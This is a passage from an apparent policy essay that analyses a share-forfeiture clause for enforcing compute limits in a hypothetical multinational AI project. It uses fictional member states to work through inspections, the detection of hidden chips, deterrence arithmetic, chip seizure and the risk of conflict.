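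A member that refuses an inspection can still open the site within 30 days and lose nothing more, but it could use that time to move the chips. Scher and colleagues would let officials search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before an inspection, and the clause extends that right to the whole cure period. If the site is still closed on day 30, the penalty is the same as for a secret training run. A secret run has no cure period because the offender keeps what it learned. If it had one, Corvia could train in secret, stop when caught and face no penalty, much as a government can break trade rules without penalty until the WTO's deadline.

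Sending the shares to outsiders removes a motive for false accusations. If the project cancelled Corvia's $40 billion of shares instead, Delmark's holding would gain almost $18 billion in value. But members that receive nothing might agree not to penalize Corvia in return for a private payment. The fund makes such a deal harder, because dozens of countries would have to consent to it. This is close to Schelling's idea of placing bets with too many people to buy off. The drawback is that the victims get no compensation.

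The four months' notice that Finke recommends would be too short for this project. A hundred thousand H100 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a member could announce its departure, start training and almost finish before its duties ended. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The clause adopts both rules and returns the shares only after a final inspection.

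### Getting the stake back

Corvia regains its access, votes and frozen shares after two years without another breach, if it puts the secret chips under seal and accepts additional inspections. It does not get the $40 billion back, but it can buy new shares when the project next sells some. If the court later finds that the certificate was wrong, however, Corvia recovers everything. To make that possible, the fund may not sell forfeited shares for two years.

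The clause requires additional inspections because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, finding one secret data centre makes everyone wonder whether there are others. They suggest that an offender could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive checks, but only if the breach has not given it too large a lead. The clause can't guarantee that condition, because inspectors can seal chips but can't prove that Corvia has erased every copy of the model it trained.

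Allowing recovery also makes the threat smaller. Suppose access is worth $10 billion a year to Corvia. A certified secret run would then cost it two years of access and $40 billion in shares, or $60 billion in total. Taking all its shares would raise the loss to $80 billion, but would leave Corvia less reason to cooperate afterwards.

### What the clause deters and what errors cost

If inspectors have a 70% chance of discovering a secret run in time, and the rest of the procedure then works 90% of the time, Corvia has a 63% chance of paying the penalty. By the condition used earlier, the clause deters a breach if Corvia would gain less than 63% of $60 billion, or about $38 billion. That would deter many breaches with commercial motives, such as giving a national company a better model than its competitors have.

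The 70% is a guess, but there is some evidence about what it depends on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. To finish in four months, Corvia would need ten times as many chips, and therefore a site well above that 10-megawatt threshold.

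It could try to hide them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. No single detection method would rule one out, so the paper recommends combining several, including underwater microphones and unmanned submarines.

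Detection will probably get harder. If better methods let Corvia train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, it could do so in four months with 10,000 chips, and satellites might miss them. As the necessary computing power shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks. They also report that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner. If the chance of detection fell to 30%, the clause would deter a breach only if the gain were below about $16 billion. The smaller training run would also fall under the 10²⁷ limit, so the members would have to lower the limit before inspectors could certify a breach.

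Suppose inspectors wrongly certify a breach by any given honest member once in fifty years. In nine cases out of ten, the court or the other members correct the mistake within two months, and Corvia loses about $1.7 billion worth of access. In the tenth case, it loses the full $60 billion. These errors cost Corvia an average of about $150 million a year, compared with $1.2 billion without the appeal and the vote. Both amounts are small compared with the $10 billion a year that access is worth, so an honest Corvia has good reason to stay.

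With five members, though, inspectors would wrongly accuse a member about once a decade. The members will almost certainly face a false alarm, so the clause has to work well when one happens.

### When a lead is worth more than any stake

A state that leaves to race alone may hope to gain much more than $38 billion. Suppose Corvia produces $2 trillion of goods and services a year and a decisive lead in AI would permanently raise this by a fifth. Discounted as in the Kyoto example, the lead would be worth $7.6 trillion today. The value of a secret run depends on how likely it is to produce such a lead.

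| Chance of a decisive lead | Expected gain | Loss needed to deter it | Does the clause deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $19 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | $38 billion | $60 billion | Barely |
| 1% | $76 billion | $121 billion | No |
| 3.5% | $266 billion | $422 billion | No, and the whole project is worth less |
| 10% | $760 billion | $1.2 trillion | No, and the project would have to be three times as large |

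Corvia's own stake is no longer enough to deter a breach once the chance of a decisive lead passes about 0.5%. At about 3.5%, no stake would be enough. Even if Corvia owned the entire project, forfeiting it along with two years of access would be a loss of $420 billion, and a 63% chance of that loss deters a breach only if the expected gain is at most $265 billion. Raising more capital wouldn't help much, because members of a richer project usually expect more from AI, and so more from a decisive lead.

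A monetary estimate may also understate the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie mention missile defences advanced enough to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. If Corvia won, shares in the project would also lose value, so it would lose little by forfeiting its own.

However, one hidden project may have only a small chance of gaining a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China, worked out by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 1.5% of the world's frontier chips is about 300,000. If each matched an H100, they could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks. A hidden project could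 therefore break the limit much more easily than it could gain a decisive lead, at least while everyone else has far more computing power.

The calculation so far also leaves out the danger to Corvia itself from the race that would follow as others responded. Aarne and Petrie's model from the previous section includes that danger. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state does better to stay in the agreement as long as breaking out first would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 times as much as the current balance, the threshold falls to 56%.

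A forfeitable stake can be added to their model. Write s for the stake as a fraction of everything the state already has, q for the chance of losing it, d for the chance of catastrophe, U for the value of winning and w for the first defector's chance of winning. The state stays in if

w < (1 + q × s) ÷ ((1 − d) × U).

Corvia's whole economy is worth $38 trillion when valued in the same way as the lead, so a loss of $60 billion makes s about 0.0016. This raises the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so forfeiture adds almost no deterrence against a serious attempt to win the race.

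The first defector's head start matters far more. Aarne and Petrie expect that if others detected a breach quickly, the defector's chance of winning might stay close to 50%, well below either threshold. The 24-hour inspections and the immediate loss of research access are therefore the clause's most useful parts against an attempt to win, because they shorten the head start, while the threat of losing equity mainly deters smaller breaches.

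Their simple model probably makes the agreement look better than it is. It treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it would to many governments. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. A government that doubts those risks would have much less reason to hold back from racing, and shares in the project wouldn't compensate for that.

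### A member that denies the inspectors' authority

Suppose Corvia declares the certificate void, as Iran, Russia and China did with the E3's notification in 2025. The snapback clause gave nobody the job of settling that dispute. Here the custodian checks three signatures against the list Corvia approved, and the 90 days continue unless the court rules for Corvia. The bank already has the signed transfer forms, and the operators who would cut off research access work in other countries.

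The penalty therefore still applies despite Corvia's denial, but it may not stop the secret run. Corvia can expel the inspectors and keep the $35 billion of project chips on its territory. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, and that has not stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons. After taking Corvia's shares, the other members would still have to decide what to do about its data centre.

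### A member that the others are afraid to punish

If Delmark breaks the agreement, no other government has to accuse it or vote against it after the inspection. This is a large improvement on Forethought's draft, under which the United States could block any penalty against itself. But Delmark can still press the other four governments to stop the penalty, and only three of them have to agree.

If each of the four independently had a 50% chance of giving in, Delmark would escape 31% of the time, and its overall chance of incurring the penalty would fall from 63% to about 43%. The real chance of a penalty could be much lower, because a threat to stop selling chips would frighten all four at once. Requiring all four votes would cut Delmark's chance of escape to 6% on the same assumption, but it would let one hostile state keep a false alarm in place against a small member. The drafters could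 require unanimity only when the accused owns more than a quarter of the project, if Delmark would sign that.

Delmark might not sign anything. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning alone would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. They suggest that weaker states could offer concessions. If these raised the agreement's value to the leader by a tenth, the threshold would fall to about 8%. A larger share of the profits would be a reasonable concession. Delmark would probably ask for an exemption from forfeiture instead, but granting it would leave the clause binding only on the members least able to win a race.

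### A false alarm during a crisis

Now suppose that Ardal and Corvia move troops to their border. Ardal demands an inspection of a Corvian data centre, but Corvia has closed its airspace, so the inspectors can't arrive within 24 hours. The inspectors truthfully certify that nobody admitted them. Foreign operators then cut off part of Corvia's AI in the middle of the confrontation, and Corvia's generals may take this for the start of an attack.

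Keeping essential services connected reduces the danger, but the clause needs one more exception. Corvia should be able to stop the countdown and recover its research access by cutting power to the data centre. Outsiders can confirm the shutdown from the centre's electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the reliable fallback when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. A guilty Corvia would gain nothing by inventing a crisis, because the shutdown would also stop its training run.

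The exception doesn't work if the suspected site is an air base that Corvia says contains no AI chips, because Corvia can't turn off an air base during a confrontation. In that case, inspectors should be able to extend the cure period by 30 days if they certify that travel was unsafe. After that, Corvia would depend on the vote. Ardal would be unlikely to help, so Brenna, Delmark and Estria would all have to. If one of those three were also hostile, Corvia could still lose $40 billion of shares despite being innocent, until the court restored them.

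### A host that seizes the chips

Delmark could also send soldiers to seize the project's data centres on its territory, which would be easy to detect. It would gain $60 billion of chips, but forfeiting all its shares would cost it a 40% claim on the remaining $340 billion, or $136 billion. On paper, it would hold $60 billion instead of the $160 billion its stake was worth before, a loss of $100 billion. The drafters should make forfeiture of all shares the penalty for such an open breach, because forfeiting only two-thirds would reduce Delmark's loss to about $55 billion.

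In a race, however, the chips are worth more than their price. At 2025 prices, $60 billion buys about 1.9 million H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days if Delmark could link them efficiently. Delmark might also capture any model running there. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown dependable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point, but their analysis excludes disputes over sovereignty, in which soldiers occupying the building would also control the power switch.

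This is why the clause limits Delmark to 30% of the chips. After a seizure, the other four would still have more than twice its project computing power and could respond. If Delmark held half the chips, as the United States would in Forethought's plan, the two sides would start with equal computing power. Scher and colleagues mention the stronger option of putting important infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew. That protects the project from Delmark, but the members would then have to worry about a new host that has no shares to forfeit.

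### Would an expelled member be more likely to attack?

Forfeiture could make a violent response more likely. While Corvia owns 15% of the project, it would lose $30 billion and its access to the models by destroying all the project's chips. After forfeiture, it has only the $20 billion of frozen shares, and the same attack would cost it $10 billion. If the clause took everything, Corvia would lose nothing of its own by attacking.

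An expelled Corvia would also have more to fear from the project. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of two economies that grow by 150% and 100% a year because of AI. After ten years the first is nine times as large as the second and could easily crush it. Corvia would expect to fall behind in this way, and Aarne and Petrie worry that states in that position may use their military strength while they still have it. The strategists quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* think that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate AI alone, either by covertly interfering with training or by attacking physically. Corvia might see a project that had just expelled it as such an attempt.

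Defenders of the clause can answer that the risk of war with Delmark was always what prevented an attack on the data centres there, and that a loss of $30 billion is minor by comparison. They can also ask what the members would do about a secret training run without the clause. In Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would first try measures such as sanctions and asset restrictions, and could then turn to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. An automatic penalty gives the members something to do before that, and gives Corvia 90 days in which the underlying dispute can still be settled.

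This answer works well for the months before the shares change hands, but it is weaker afterwards, when Corvia has already been penalised and may still be training its model. The drafters can reduce the danger by leaving an expelled state with something to lose. The frozen shares and the route back to membership partly do this. The project could also promise never to use its AI against the territory of a former member that had stopped its secret run. Forethought's draft already includes a similar promise to well-behaved countries outside the project. Corvia would have to believe the project's promise, which would be easier if Corvian observers could stay in the data centres.

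The members can also make an attack less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the main danger is the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Spreading the chips over five countries provides some of that resilience, since Corvia would have to strike four other states to stop the project. But it wouldn't reassure a government that expected the project to make it powerless. Permanent exclusion could give such a government a reason to attack, whether or not it had any shares left to lose.
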